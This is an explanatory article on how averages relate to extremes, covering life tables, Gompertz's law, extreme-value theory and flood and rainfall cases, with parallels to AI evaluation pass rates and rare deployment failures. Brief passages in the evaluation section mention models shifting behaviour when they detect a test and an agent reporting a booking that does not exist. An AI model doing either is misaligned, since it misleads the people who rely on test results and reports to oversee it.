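# Averages and extremes in human lifespans and AI evaluations

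## Means, tails and maximum values

The average of a set of numbers can change while its extremes barely move, and vice versa. The mean, or ordinary average, describes the centre of a group, but describing its rarest and largest values requires other tools. This matters when people publish averages but worry about extremes, as they do with human lifespans and tests of artificial intelligence (AI).

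For lifetimes, the published average is life expectancy, the mean age at death implied by a set of death rates, usually those of one calendar year. Life expectancy at birth has more than doubled in the last two centuries (Medford, Christensen and colleagues, *A Cohort Comparison of Lifespan After Age 100 in Denmark and Sweden*, 2019). The longest documented life, that of Jeanne Calment of France, lasted 122 years and 164 days. It exceeded the previous record by more than four and three-quarter years, according to Medford and Vaupel's *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are* (2019). The oldest living person, Ethel Caterham, turned 117 in August 2026 (ABC News, *World's oldest living person celebrates 117th birthday*, 2026). The question is what we can infer about the oldest people from life expectancy. For AI, the published average is usually the share of test questions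 a model gets right, and the parallel question is what we can infer from that score about the model's worst behaviour.

### Describing a distribution

A distribution is the full account of which values occur and how often. For a fair die it consists of the numbers one to six with a chance of one in six each; for lifetimes it is the share of people who die at each age. The mean is the sum of the values divided by how many there are. Take two imaginary groups of ten people, with these ages at death:

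- First group: 76, 77, 78, 79, 80, 80, 81, 82, 83, 84
- Second group: 70, 72, 74, 75, 77, 78, 80, 81, 83, 110

Both lists add up to 800, so both means are 80. The sample maximum, the largest value in a set of observations, is 84 in the first group and 110 in the second. Someone who knew only the means could not tell which group had the 110-year-old. The mean can also change without the maximum changing. If the person in the second group who died at 70 had lived to 80, the mean would be 81 and the maximum would still be 110.

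A quantile is the level that a chosen share of the values do not exceed. The median is the quantile for one half, and the 90th percentile is the one for nine-tenths. In both groups nine people out of ten died at 83 or younger, so the 90th percentile is 83 in both. The groups now match on two summaries, but their maxima still differ by 26 years. Quantiles are robust to extreme values by construction. If the oldest person in the second group had reached 150, the 90th percentile would still be 83. Learning about rarer cases requires a higher quantile, such as the age that one person in 1,000 reaches, and estimating it takes far more than ten observations.

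The tail of a distribution holds its rare, extreme values, and researchers choose where it begins. Medford and colleagues, who studied people who had already reached 100, treated roughly the top six per cent of ages at death as the tail. They also describe an older measure of the tail's length by the demographer James Vaupel, which is the highest age reached minus the age that only the longest-lived tenth reached. By that measure, the tail is one year long in the first group and 27 years long in the second.

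The survival function gives the probability that a value exceeds a given level. For lifetimes, this is the chance of living past a given age. Four in ten people in the first group lived past 80, compared with three in ten in the second. Nobody in the first group lived past 85, but one in ten in the second did. Quantiles give the same information in reverse, starting from a share of people and giving an age. Both also apply to quantities other than ages. For example, the survival function can give the probability that a computer takes more than ten seconds to respond, or that an accident costs more than $1,000.

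The hazard is the death or failure rate at a given point among those that have lasted until then. Demographers call it the force of mortality. Suppose that of 1,000 people born in one year, 100 reach the age of 95 and 25 of those die before 96. Those deaths are 2.5 per cent of the original group but 25 per cent of the people who reached 95, and the hazard is based on the second figure. Strictly, the hazard is a rate at an instant, not a probability over a year. Rootzén and Zholud (2017) explain in *Human life is unlimited* that, with years as the unit, the chance of dying tomorrow is 1/365 of today's force of mortality. A force of mortality of 0.365 per year therefore means a one in a thousand chance of dying tomorrow.

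Survival and hazard describe the same distribution, and either can be calculated from the other. Survival to 110 depends on the risk of death at every earlier age, so it can rise because fewer people die at 70, whereas the hazard at 110 measures the risk of death only among people who reach that age.

Wilmoth, in *In Search of Limits*, complains that the term "life span" is habitually used vaguely. It can mean the age that one individual reaches or the longest life possible for the species, while the *mean* life span is life expectancy. It is clearer to use "lifetime" for how long one person lives and "lifespan limit" for the upper end, if there is one, of the distribution of lifetimes. The record of 122 years is a sample maximum, so any limit must lie at or above it, possibly far above. As Scientific American points out, world records for longevity can only rise. A new record alone is therefore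 weak evidence that the survival chances of the very old have improved.

### Why a maximum depends on the number of cases

Adding one person to a group can raise or lower its mean, but only slightly if the group is large. It can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. Larger samples therefore tend to have larger maxima, even when nothing about the people has changed.

Suppose one person in 1,000 lives past 105 and lifetimes are independent. A village of 100 people has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one such person. In a town of 1,000 the chance is about 63 per cent, and in a city of 10,000 it is practically certain. All three places have the same survival function and the same expected lifetime. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the mean, as measured by the standard error, because chance errors tend to cancel, but it does not raise the mean.

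Real data show the same pattern with some noise. Medford and colleagues collected the exact ages at death of Danes and Swedes who were born between 1870 and 1904 and lived to at least 100:

| Group | People | Mean age at death | Highest age at death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish men | 1,295 | 101.68 | 108.83 |
| Swedish men | 2,183 | 101.68 | 111.35 |
| Danish women | 4,681 | 101.93 | 111.31 |
| Swedish women | 8,772 | 101.94 | 113.00 |

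The four means lie within about three months of each other, while the maxima span more than four years. Among both men and women, the larger national group has the higher maximum. Group size is probably not the whole explanation. The Swedish men's ages were also slightly more spread out than the Danish men's, and a maximum is erratic because it depends on a single person. The maximum for the 2,183 Swedish men was slightly higher than the maximum for more than twice as many Danish women. For such reasons, Medford and colleagues preferred high quantiles to maxima when they looked for trends. A quantile is defined by a fixed share of the group, so it does not rise just because the group grows.

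Rootzén and Zholud note that the record age will rise as researchers observe more people over 110, even if the distribution of their lifetimes stays the same. Wilmoth points out that populations have grown mostly because mortality fell, so it is hard to say how much of the rise in maximum age is due to larger populations and how much to better survival.

"The worst case" therefore has no meaning until someone states the number of cases. The worst of 100 uses of an AI model is a different quantity from the worst of a billion uses of the same model. The type of use also has to be stated, because a billion requests for recipes and a billion requests to manage a company's servers have different distributions of outcomes. Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that describes how the maximum grows with the number of cases, and it is used to extrapolate beyond the largest values in a sample.

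### What an AI evaluation measures

An evaluation is a test for an AI system. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes the procedure as giving the system an input and then applying a rule to the output to decide whether it succeeded. Here, an item is one question or task, and a run is one attempt at an item by a model. Anthropic calls an attempt a "trial", and so does the guide for outside testers in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), where "testing run" means a whole set of evaluations. Repeated runs are useful because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can succeed at an item on one run and fail on the next.

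The grader, which scores the run, can be code that compares the answer with a key or checks that a program works, a second language model that follows written criteria, or a person. If an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) is asked to book a flight, it may end by reporting a booking that does not exist, so a reliable grader checks the database for the reservation. Graders can also fail good solutions. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 once found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the imaginary customer a better result, but failed the item because the test's designers had not foreseen that solution.

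The pass rate is the share of runs that the grader accepts. If a model attempts 200 items five times each and succeeds in 900 of the 1,000 runs, its pass rate is 90 per cent. Like life expectancy, this is a mean. It is the average when each success counts as one and each failure as zero. The pass rate is the same whether the failures are spread across many items or the model fails the same 20 items every time. Users who need consistency care about something closer to the worst of several runs, which depends on how many runs there are. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75 per cent of attempts at a task succeeds in all three of three attempts only about 42 per cent of the time.

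A pass rate can also be used to estimate more than one quantity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Most readers of a score want to know the second. Accuracy in deployment, when people use the model for real purposes, may differ from both because their questions may not resemble those in the benchmark.

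Some failures appear in deployment but not in testing because deployment involves far more uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that responds safely throughout a small trial but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. This can happen without any change in the model. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses will probably not appear in a test of 1,000 runs, but a million uses of the same kind should produce about ten failures.

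The other part is a difference in conditions, which a larger test of the same sort does not fix. Evaluators use the term external validity for how well test results hold in the real world. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model's behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests an evaluation, and that a model may notice such cues without mentioning them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by a team of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the phrase "evaluation gap" to mean that performance before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. It also reports that it had become more common for models to tell tests from deployment. A death rate measured in one country can mislead about another for much the same reason, but being studied by demographers does not change the age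 at which people die.

### How often and how badly

The failure rate is the probability that one use of a model, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, ends in a given failure. Severity is how much harm the failure does. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" does not include frequency, so a single death that an AI system leads to, directly or indirectly, is enough to qualify.

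Averaging can hide severe errors, just as it hid the 110-year-old. Suppose two models are each used a million times. If the first makes 10,000 errors that cost the user $1 each, and the second makes ten that cost $1,000 each, both cause $10,000 of harm, or a mean of one cent per use. But the largest single loss is a thousand times greater with the second model. A pass rate would be even more misleading because it counts every failure equally, so the first model would score 99 per cent and the second 99.999 per cent.

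The severity of failures has a distribution with its own tail, so one can ask how severe the worst of a given number of cases is likely to be, just as demographers ask how long the longest of a given number of lives is likely to be. Grades of only "pass" or "fail" can't be used to answer this question because they don't distinguish between mild and severe failures. The remaining question is whether a failure will happen at least once in a given number of uses. If the uses are independent, the probability depends only on the failure rate and the number of uses.

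## How life expectancy is calculated and what moves it

Statisticians calculate life expectancy with a life table, which applies a set of death rates to an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns until all have died. They don't average the ages of everyone who died last year, because the result would depend on how many people of each age happened to be alive.

### Reading a life table

Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, give a row for every year of age. Five of their rows show how the calculation works:

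| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Alive at this age | Deaths within the year | Person-years lived in the year | Person-years from this age on | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55% | 100,000 | 553 | 99,515 | 7,897,103 | 79.0 |
| 65 | 1.27% | 84,133 | 1,070 | 83,598 | 1,654,181 | 19.7 |
| 80 | 4.62% | 58,997 | 2,723 | 57,635 | 552,320 | 9.4 |
| 90 | 13.80% | 25,811 | 3,563 | 24,030 | 119,305 | 4.6 |
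| 100 and over | – | 2,116 | 2,116 (all later deaths) | 4,709 (all later years) | 4,709 | 2.2 |

A life table starts with the death rate at each age, which is the number of people who died at that age during the year divided by the number alive at that age in the middle of it. As Bell and Miller (2005) explain in *Life Tables for the United States Social Security Area 1900-2100*, statisticians convert these rates into the probability that someone who reaches one birthday will die before the next. They calculate the rest of the table from those probabilities. Of the table's 100,000 newborns, 553 die in the first year, which leaves 99,447. Statisticians then apply the probability for one-year-olds to those 99,447, and repeat the calculation for each later age.

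A person-year is one year lived by one person. The 99,447 babies who survive their first year contribute one person-year each. The 553 who die contribute 68 between them, or about 45 days each, because many infant deaths happen soon after birth. The person-years at all ages add up to 7,897,103, and dividing by the 100,000 babies gives a life expectancy at birth of 79.0 years.

The same division works from any later age. At 65, dividing 1,654,181 person-years by 84,133 survivors gives 19.7 more years. People who reach 65 therefore die at 84.7 on average, since deaths before 65 no longer count. For those who reach 100, the average is 102.2. Each average covers a smaller group than the one before, and one can change while another does not.

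Although the group's mean age at death is 79, more than half of its members are still alive at 83, and the most common age at death is 88. The mean is lower because some members die early.

### Period and cohort figures

These life expectancies are all period figures, which use the death rates of a single calendar year. A period figure for 2024 uses that year's death rate for 80-year-olds, although a baby born in 2024 will face the 2104 rate at that age. A cohort figure uses the death rates that people born in the same year face at each age, so it requires a forecast if any of them are still alive.

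Period and cohort life expectancy can differ by years. According to the UK's Office for National Statistics, girls born in the UK in 2024 have a period life expectancy of 83.3 years and a cohort life expectancy of 90.2. For boys the figures are 79.4 and 86.9. The cohort figures are higher because they assume that death rates will fall in the future. For girls, the cohort figure ranges from 87.1 if death rates improve more slowly than assumed to 94.0 if they improve faster.

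The choice of table matters even more for estimates of how many people reach very old ages. In the US period table, 2.1 per cent of newborns reach 100, whereas the UK statisticians expect 19.1 per cent of girls and 12.0 per cent of boys born in 2024 to do so. The two countries differ somewhat, but most of that gap arises because the UK statisticians assume that death rates will fall over the next century.

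Period life expectancy also changes with temporary events. World life expectancy at birth fell to 70.9 years during the COVID-19 pandemic and was back at 73.3 in 2024, according to *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*, a United Nations announcement published by Scoop. The drop reflected the death rates of those years and did not mean that babies born then would die two years earlier than babies born later.

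### Saving infants

Life expectancy can change a lot even when old people live just as long as before. If 20 of 100 children die at age 1 and the other 80 die at an average age of 75, the mean age at death is (20 × 1 + 80 × 75) / 100, or 60.2 years. If only 1 child dies at age 1 and the other 99 die at an average age of 75, the mean is (1 × 1 + 99 × 75) / 100, or 74.3 years. Life expectancy is 14 years higher in the second case, although people who survive infancy die at 75 on average in both.

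The tail does change a little, because 99 people now reach adulthood instead of 80, an increase of 24 per cent, and more people means more chances of a very long life. Suppose that half of the very oldest people die each year. The larger group would then take a bit under four months to shrink to the size of the original one, so the age of the last survivor would typically rise by about that much, compared with a 14-year rise in the mean.

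### What has happened at birth, at 65 and at 100

The historical record partly resembles this example. World life expectancy at birth was 46.4 years in 1950, according to UN data in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026). Joseph Chamie, a former director of the UN Population Division, gives rounded world figures for older ages in IPS's *Older Men and Women Living Longer* (2025). The Social Security Administration's *Period Life Expectancy* (2024) gives US figures going back to 1940.

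Life expectancy figures at age 100 are harder to find. The Office for National Statistics does not routinely publish life expectancies beyond that age because it considers them too uncertain. *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good*, a post by Blair Fix on the blog Economics from the Top Down, gives a world figure, which Fix calculated by averaging UN country tables weighted by population. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Life Expectancy at Age 100* gives national figures by decade.

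| Group | Earlier | Later | Gain in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, at birth | 46.4 (1950) | 73.3 (2024) | 26.9 |
| US women, at birth | 65.7 (1940) | 81.4 (2024) | 15.7 |
| US women, at 65 | 13.4 (1940) | 20.8 (2024) | 7.4 |
| World, women at 65 | 12 (1950) | 19 (2025) | 7 |
| World, women at 80 | 5 (1950) | 9 (2025) | 4 |
| Swedish women, at 100 | 1.46 (1930s) | 2.01 (1980s) | 0.55 |
| World, at 100 | 1.1 (1950) | 1.5 (2023) | 0.4 |

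The world figure at 100 is the least reliable number here. Fix himself warns that centenarians are rare and that an odd jump in the mid-1970s looks like the result of a change in method. The Swedish levels are higher, but the gain is roughly the same size, so "about half a year in half a century" is a fair summary. The early national figures are also noisy, because the Institute required only 100 person-years to publish one.

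Life expectancy rose at older ages too. In France, the expected age at death rose from 57 in 1816 to 84 in 2023 for a ten-year-old, and from 76 to 87 for a 65-year-old, according to Our World in Data (2025). The infant example therefore explains much of the rise in the mean, but it leaves out that older people also live longer, at least up to their eighties.

The half-year gain reflects a substantial drop in mortality, because death rates after 100 are so high that even a large reduction adds little time. If the hazard after 100 were constant, life expectancy at 100 would be one divided by the hazard. On that simplification, the Swedish women's hazard fell from about 0.68 to 0.50 per year, or by roughly a quarter.

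Researchers disagree about whether centenarians' lifespans have kept increasing. Among the Danish and Swedish centenarians compared earlier, the mean age at death stayed roughly constant from cohort to cohort. But Medford reports in *Contrasting trends in centenarian lifespans in Denmark and Sweden* that the longest-lived six per cent of the Danes died at older ages in the most recent cohorts, while the longest-lived Swedes did not.

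*Centenarian Survival* (2019) presents four female populations in which death rates above age 100 fell from cohort to cohort and life expectancy at 100 tended to rise. It also reports that individuals' risk of death fell faster than the group's average. Selection is one possible explanation. When few people reach 100, those who do are unusually robust. As survival improves, frailer people join them and slow the fall in the group's average risk. A flat life expectancy at 100 could therefore hide some improvement in individuals' survival.

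### Are the gains slowing?

The slump and rebound around the pandemic make it hard to judge the long-run pace of change from recent figures. US life expectancy rose by 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024, its third yearly rise in a row, and fewer deaths from unintentional injuries accounted for 45 per cent of the positive contributions. Compared with 2019, though, Arias and colleagues find gains of only 0.1 years for the White population and 0.2 for the Asian population, no change for the Black population, and declines for the Hispanic and Native American populations. The King's Fund, a health think tank, describes life expectancy in England as stalled.

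The life table gives a firmer reason to expect slower gains in rich countries. American life expectancy at birth would rise by only 0.4 years if no baby died in its first year, and by 5.7 years, to 84.7, if nobody died before 65. Any further gain would have to come from people over 65 living longer.

World life expectancy rose by an average of about a quarter of a year per year during the 20th century, according to Economics from the Top Down. The Office for National Statistics projects a slower rise in period life expectancy for UK girls, from 83.3 years in 2024 to 88.3 in 2074, or about a tenth of a year per year.

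### When the whole curve moves

So far the mean looks like a poor guide to the oldest ages. There is a good case on the other side, and it rests on Gompertz's law, which the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz proposed in 1825. The law holds that the adult hazard rises exponentially with age:

h(x) = a·e^(bx)

Here x is age, a sets the overall level and b sets how fast the hazard rises. The hazard doubles every ln 2 / b years. In the 2024 US table, the hazard rises from about 0.013 per year at age 65 to about 0.256 at 95. That is a factor of 20 in 30 years, so b ≈ 0.1 and the doubling time is about seven years.

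Because seven years of ageing doubles the hazard, halving it at every age gives an 87-year-old the hazard that an 80-year-old had before, and a 107-year-old that of a 100-year-old. In symbols, ½·a·e^(bx) equals a·e^(b(x − 7)), so the curve shifts seven years to the right and keeps its shape. The mean rises by about seven years, and so does the age that one person in 100,000 reaches. If mortality changes in this way, the shift in the tail can be inferred from the shift in the mean.

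Halving the death rate at every age would turn the probability of surviving to any given age into its square root, so the share of Americans reaching 100 would rise from 2.1 per cent to 14.5 per cent. Life expectancy at birth would rise to about 87. That is slightly more than Gompertz's law predicts, partly because the change would also prevent deaths in childhood and early adulthood.

The law also explains the UK projection. The statisticians assume that in the long run death rates up to age 90 will fall by 1.1 per cent a year. At that pace a death rate takes 63 years to halve, which adds about seven years to life expectancy, or a ninth of a year per calendar year. Gaining a quarter of a year per calendar year would require death rates to fall by about 2.5 per cent a year.

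The exponential is an approximation even where data are plentiful. In the US table, the hazard takes about nine years to double between 65 and 75 but only about six between 85 and 95. Bell and Miller note that actuaries have come to rely less on such formulas as the data have improved. Some researchers think that death rates level off after about 105, and *Modelling the age distribution of longevity leaders* (Kiss, Németh and Vető, 2024) uses a modified Gompertz law that allows for a slowdown.

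The larger problem is that death rates have not fallen by the same proportion at every age. Economics from the Top Down compares countries since 1950 and finds that a 50-year difference in life expectancy at birth goes with a difference of more than 100-fold in infant mortality but only about twofold in death rates at 99. The UK projection also assumes uneven improvement, which tapers from age 91 and is zero from 110, even in the optimistic variant. Life expectancy rises in these projections while the death rate at 110 is assumed to stop falling eventually, so the projected rise is not evidence about how long a 110-year-old will live.

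What links the mean to the tail is therefore the ages at which the hazard falls. Four imaginary changes to the 2024 US table give these approximate results:

| Change | Life expectancy at birth | Share reaching 100 | Life expectancy at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 2.1% | 2.2 |
| No deaths in the first year | 79.4 | 2.1% | 2.2 |
| No deaths before 65 | 84.7 | 2.5% | 2.2 |
| Every hazard cut by 40% | 84.8 | 10% | 3.2 |
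| Hazard halved from age 100 only | 79.0 | 2.1% | 3.7 |

Eliminating deaths before 65 and cutting the risk of death at every age by 40 per cent produce nearly the same life expectancy at birth, but the second change lets four times as many people live past 100 and adds a year to their life expectancy at that age. Reducing the risk of death only between 65 and 100 raises the mean and allows many more people to reach 100, but leaves the risks after that unchanged. The UK had 16,600 centenarians in 2024, twice as many as in 2004, according to the Office for National Statistics' *National life tables*, and that growth alone tends to raise the age of the oldest person.

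The last row shows the reverse case. Halving the risk of death from age 100 onwards would be a major medical advance for centenarians, but it would add only about 11 days to life expectancy at birth.

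## Extreme-value theory and the three kinds of tail

Learning about a tail requires studying the largest values. These are always few, and the question is usually about values larger than any yet observed. Extreme-value theory allows some extrapolation because the tails of very different distributions approach one of only three general shapes.

### Two limit theorems

According to the central limit theorem, if we repeatedly draw n independent values from any distribution with a finite variance (a measure of spread) and average each set, the averages approximately follow a bell-shaped normal curve when n is large. The original distribution affects only the curve's centre and width, and the width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

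The largest of n independent values is at most x only if all of them are. If F(x) is the probability that a single value is at most x, the probability for the maximum is therefore F(x)ⁿ. This formula is exact but hard to use, because it requires very precise knowledge of F. The probability that the largest of a million values is at most x is 37 per cent if F(x) is 0.999999 and 14 per cent if F(x) is 0.999998, but a sample of a few thousand values can't distinguish between these two cases.

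The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which dates from 1928 and 1943, gets round this. Suppose that the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled as n grows, settles into some fixed distribution that is more than a single point. That distribution must then belong to the generalized extreme-value family:

P(maximum ≤ x) ≈ exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ (xi) the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)}. Statisticians call the three cases Weibull (ξ < 0), Gumbel (ξ = 0) and Fréchet (ξ > 0). *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) compares the family's role for maxima to the normal curve's role for means.

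The exponential distribution, in which the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x), shows how the limit arises. The probability that the largest of n independent values is at most ln n + y is (1 − e^(−y)/n)ⁿ, which approaches the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−y)), as n grows. The maximum therefore lies near ln n, and its scatter stays about the same as n grows, whereas the scatter of a mean shrinks towards zero.

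The value of ξ depends only on the tail of the original distribution, which has no effect on the shape of the normal curve. The extreme-value theorem applies only if a limit exists, and *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model* points out that this is not guaranteed. Most continuous distributions in common use have a limit, but counts with a Poisson distribution are a standard exception.

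### Values above a threshold

Working only with maxima wastes data. If a river has three great floods in one year, a list of annual maxima includes just one of them. Pickands, Balkema and de Haan developed a version of the theory in the 1970s that uses every value above a high threshold u. Let y be the excess, the amount by which a value exceeds u. Under the same conditions as before, and for a high enough threshold, the excesses approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

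P(excess > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

At ξ = 0 this becomes e^(−y/σ). The scale σ depends on the threshold, but ξ is the same number as in the formula for maxima. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, give the corresponding hazard as 1/(σ + ξy), which makes the difference between the three cases easy to see:

| Shape parameter | Upper end | Hazard as values increase |
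|---|---|---|
| ξ below 0 | Finite, at u − σ/ξ | Rises without limit near the upper end |
| ξ = 0 | None | Constant at 1/σ |
| ξ above 0 | None | Falls |

Suppose the values are waiting times. If ξ = 0, someone who has already waited an hour past the threshold has the same expected remaining wait as someone who has just reached it. If ξ is positive, the expected remaining wait grows with the time spent waiting, and if ξ is negative, it shrinks.

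Enormous values can be very unlikely even when a distribution has no upper limit. With ξ = 0, the chance that an excess is more than 20 times σ is about two in a billion. Such values are more likely when the tail is heavy (ξ > 0). Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, note that a generalized Pareto distribution has a finite mean only if ξ is below 1, and by the same rule it has a finite variance only if ξ is below 1/2. They also note that ξ appears to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 in many applications.

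### The typical worst case among n

Q(n) is the level that one case in n exceeds. It serves as the typical size of the worst of n cases, because on average one of them exceeds it.

The number of cases above Q(n) varies. Each case stays at or below Q(n) with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n independent cases stay there with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 37 per cent, when n is large. The maximum therefore exceeds Q(n) about 63 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example of the town of 1,000 people. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020) also gives the chances of exactly one value above Q(n) (37 per cent), two (18 per cent), three (6 per cent) and four (1.5 per cent).

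Engineers call the same idea a "return level". A year's highest flow has a one in 100 chance of exceeding the 100-year flood level, and a century has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such year. So Q(n) is a poor safety margin. Someone who wants only a 5 per cent chance that any of n cases exceeds a level must plan for roughly Q(20n).

### One mean, three tails

Consider three distributions that all have a mean of 1. In the uniform distribution, every value between 0 and 2 is equally likely. The exponential distribution is the one described above. In the Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and minimum 0.5, the probability of exceeding x is (0.5/x)². Setting each probability of exceedance equal to 1/n gives Q(n):

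| | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q(n) | 2 − 2/n | ln n | 0.5√n |
| Q(10) | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Q(100) | 1.98 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Q(10,000) | 1.9998 | 9.2 | 50 |
| Q(1,000,000) | 1.999998 | 13.8 | 500 |

Among a million cases, the typical worst value is 250 times as large for the Pareto distribution as for the uniform one, although their means are identical. Small samples do not reveal this difference. Among ten cases, the Pareto distribution has the lowest typical maximum of the three, and half of its values are below 0.71. Among 100 cases, it is hard to distinguish from the exponential.

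The kind of tail determines how fast Q(n) grows. Increasing n from 10,000 to a million barely changes Q(n) for the uniform distribution, adds 4.6 for the exponential and multiplies it by ten for the Pareto. Assuming the wrong kind of tail therefore produces a larger error the further one extrapolates.

The maximum is also much less predictable when the tail is heavy. In 90 per cent of samples of a million, the largest exponential value lies between 12.7 and 16.8. For the Pareto distribution, the range is about 290 to 2,200.

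### Fitting a tail to data

These three distributions follow the generalized Pareto formula exactly. With real data, analysts have to estimate σ and ξ and hope the formula is close enough. The formula has an established use in flood engineering, where the River Nidd in England is a well-known difficult case. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) analysed 154 flood peaks above 65 cubic metres per second on the Nidd from 1934 to 1969.

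The analyst first chooses a threshold. For the Nidd, Murphy and colleagues' method selected 67.1, which leaves about 149 peaks. The analyst then finds the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. This gave σ = 23.7 and ξ = 0.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for ξ from 0.06 to 0.46. To check the fit, the analyst plots the observed quantiles against those of the fitted distribution, and the points should lie near a straight line. The observed and fitted quantiles for the Nidd agreed reasonably well.

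Only then does the analyst extrapolate. If ζ is the share of cases above the threshold, solving the formula for the level that one case in n exceeds gives:

Q(n) = u + (σ/ξ)[(nζ)^ξ − 1]

nζ is the expected number of cases above the threshold. The Nidd had about 4.3 peaks a year above 67.1 cubic metres per second, a rate of 427 a century, so the estimated 100-year flood is about 420 cubic metres per second. The estimated 1,000-year flood is about 780, although the record covers only 35 years.

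The estimate of the 100-year flood is very uncertain. With σ held fixed, it falls to about 240 at the lower end of the interval for ξ and rises to about 850 at the upper end. This range is somewhat exaggerated, because errors in σ and ξ tend to offset each other, but the estimate still depends strongly on ξ, which 149 floods are too few to determine precisely.

### The trade-off in the threshold

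The theory holds in the limit of high thresholds, but a high threshold leaves few observations to fit. Lowering it adds observations, but most of them are ordinary values that may be little help in estimating the extremes, and the fit then describes the upper part of the bulk rather than the tail.

*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and tries them on summer rainfall in the Italian city of Padova. Of 3,311 daily totals above 2 mm, 663 exceed 13.58 mm and 17 exceed 65.49 mm. In large samples, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. If ξ is near zero, the standard error is about 0.04 with 663 values and 0.24 with 17. At the higher threshold, the 95 per cent interval for ξ would therefore run from about −0.5 to 0.5, which includes all three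 kinds of tail.

Threshold stability gives some guidance on choosing a threshold. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds above one threshold, it also holds above every higher one with the same ξ. Analysts therefore plot the estimate of ξ against the threshold and look for the lowest threshold beyond which the estimate stays level, allowing for noise. On the Nidd, the estimate instead falls from about 0.5 at low thresholds, which means a very heavy tail, to about −0.5 at high ones, which means a tail with a definite end. One automated procedure chose a threshold of 149.1, which only about 15 peaks exceed. The resulting interval for ξ ran from −1.00 to 0.70, and Murphy and colleagues call the inference meaningless.

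Even a large sample may not extend far enough into the tail for the limiting distribution to be a good approximation. For normally distributed data, ξ is zero in the limit, but it converges so slowly that Belzile and Davison consider it negative for all practical purposes. A fit to such data tends to produce a finite upper endpoint, although the normal distribution has none. The same error can happen with human lifetimes when the threshold age is too low.

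Murphy and colleagues simulated 500 samples of 2,000 normally distributed values and used each sample to estimate the level that one case in 200,000 exceeds. The usual 95 per cent intervals, which treat the chosen threshold as certainly right, contained the true level only 51 per cent of the time. Allowing for uncertainty about the threshold raised this to 76 per cent and made the intervals about two-thirds wider on average.

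### What the method assumes

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the observations are independent. But floods and storms come in clusters, and a river that stays above the threshold for three days after one storm has had one flood. Analysts usually treat exceedances that are close together as one event and keep only the highest. If exceedances come in clusters of three on average, the maximum of n values behaves roughly like the maximum of n/3 independent ones. Ignoring clusters also makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

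Another assumption is that the distribution stays the same, so that past observations describe future ones. Climate change undermines this for weather. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, says its Atlas 15 of rainfall frequencies moves away from the assumption that extreme rainfall does not change significantly over time.

An extreme-value model can set its upper limit too low even when it allows the distribution to shift over time. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) reports that two research teams fitted such models to data from before the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America, and that temperatures during the heatwave exceeded the upper limits they obtained. The fitted models gave the heatwave a probability of zero, so the teams could not use them to estimate how rare it was. A negative estimate of ξ carries this risk because it implies that values above some limit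 are impossible, when the data used to estimate that limit all lie below it.

The hardest assumption to check is that the data reach the true tail. In December 1999 an airport on the Venezuelan coast recorded 410 mm of rain in one day, almost three times the highest value of the preceding 40 years. The floods and landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. Coles and Pericchi (2003) write in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* that simple extreme-value methods had previously given "no particular cause for concern". Belzile and Davison (2020) recount that a fit to the annual maxima up to 1998 implied that such an event would occur about once in 18 million years.

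Süveges and Davison fitted the rainy-season data from before the disaster with two different thresholds:

| Share of days above the threshold | ξ (standard error) | Estimated return period of 410 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.27 (0.14) | about 600 years |
| 1% | −0.03 (0.14) | about 30 million years |

Neither fit looked poor in the standard checks. The two values of ξ are barely distinguishable given their standard errors, but the return periods differ by a factor of 50,000. The lower threshold gave the more believable answer, even though a higher threshold is usually said to be closer to the limit.

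Süveges and Davison suggest that the rain came from a mixture of weather processes, a common one with a light tail and a rarer one with a heavy tail. They did not test this against weather records, but it fits the unstable estimates and would explain why the rainfall record looked harmless for so long.

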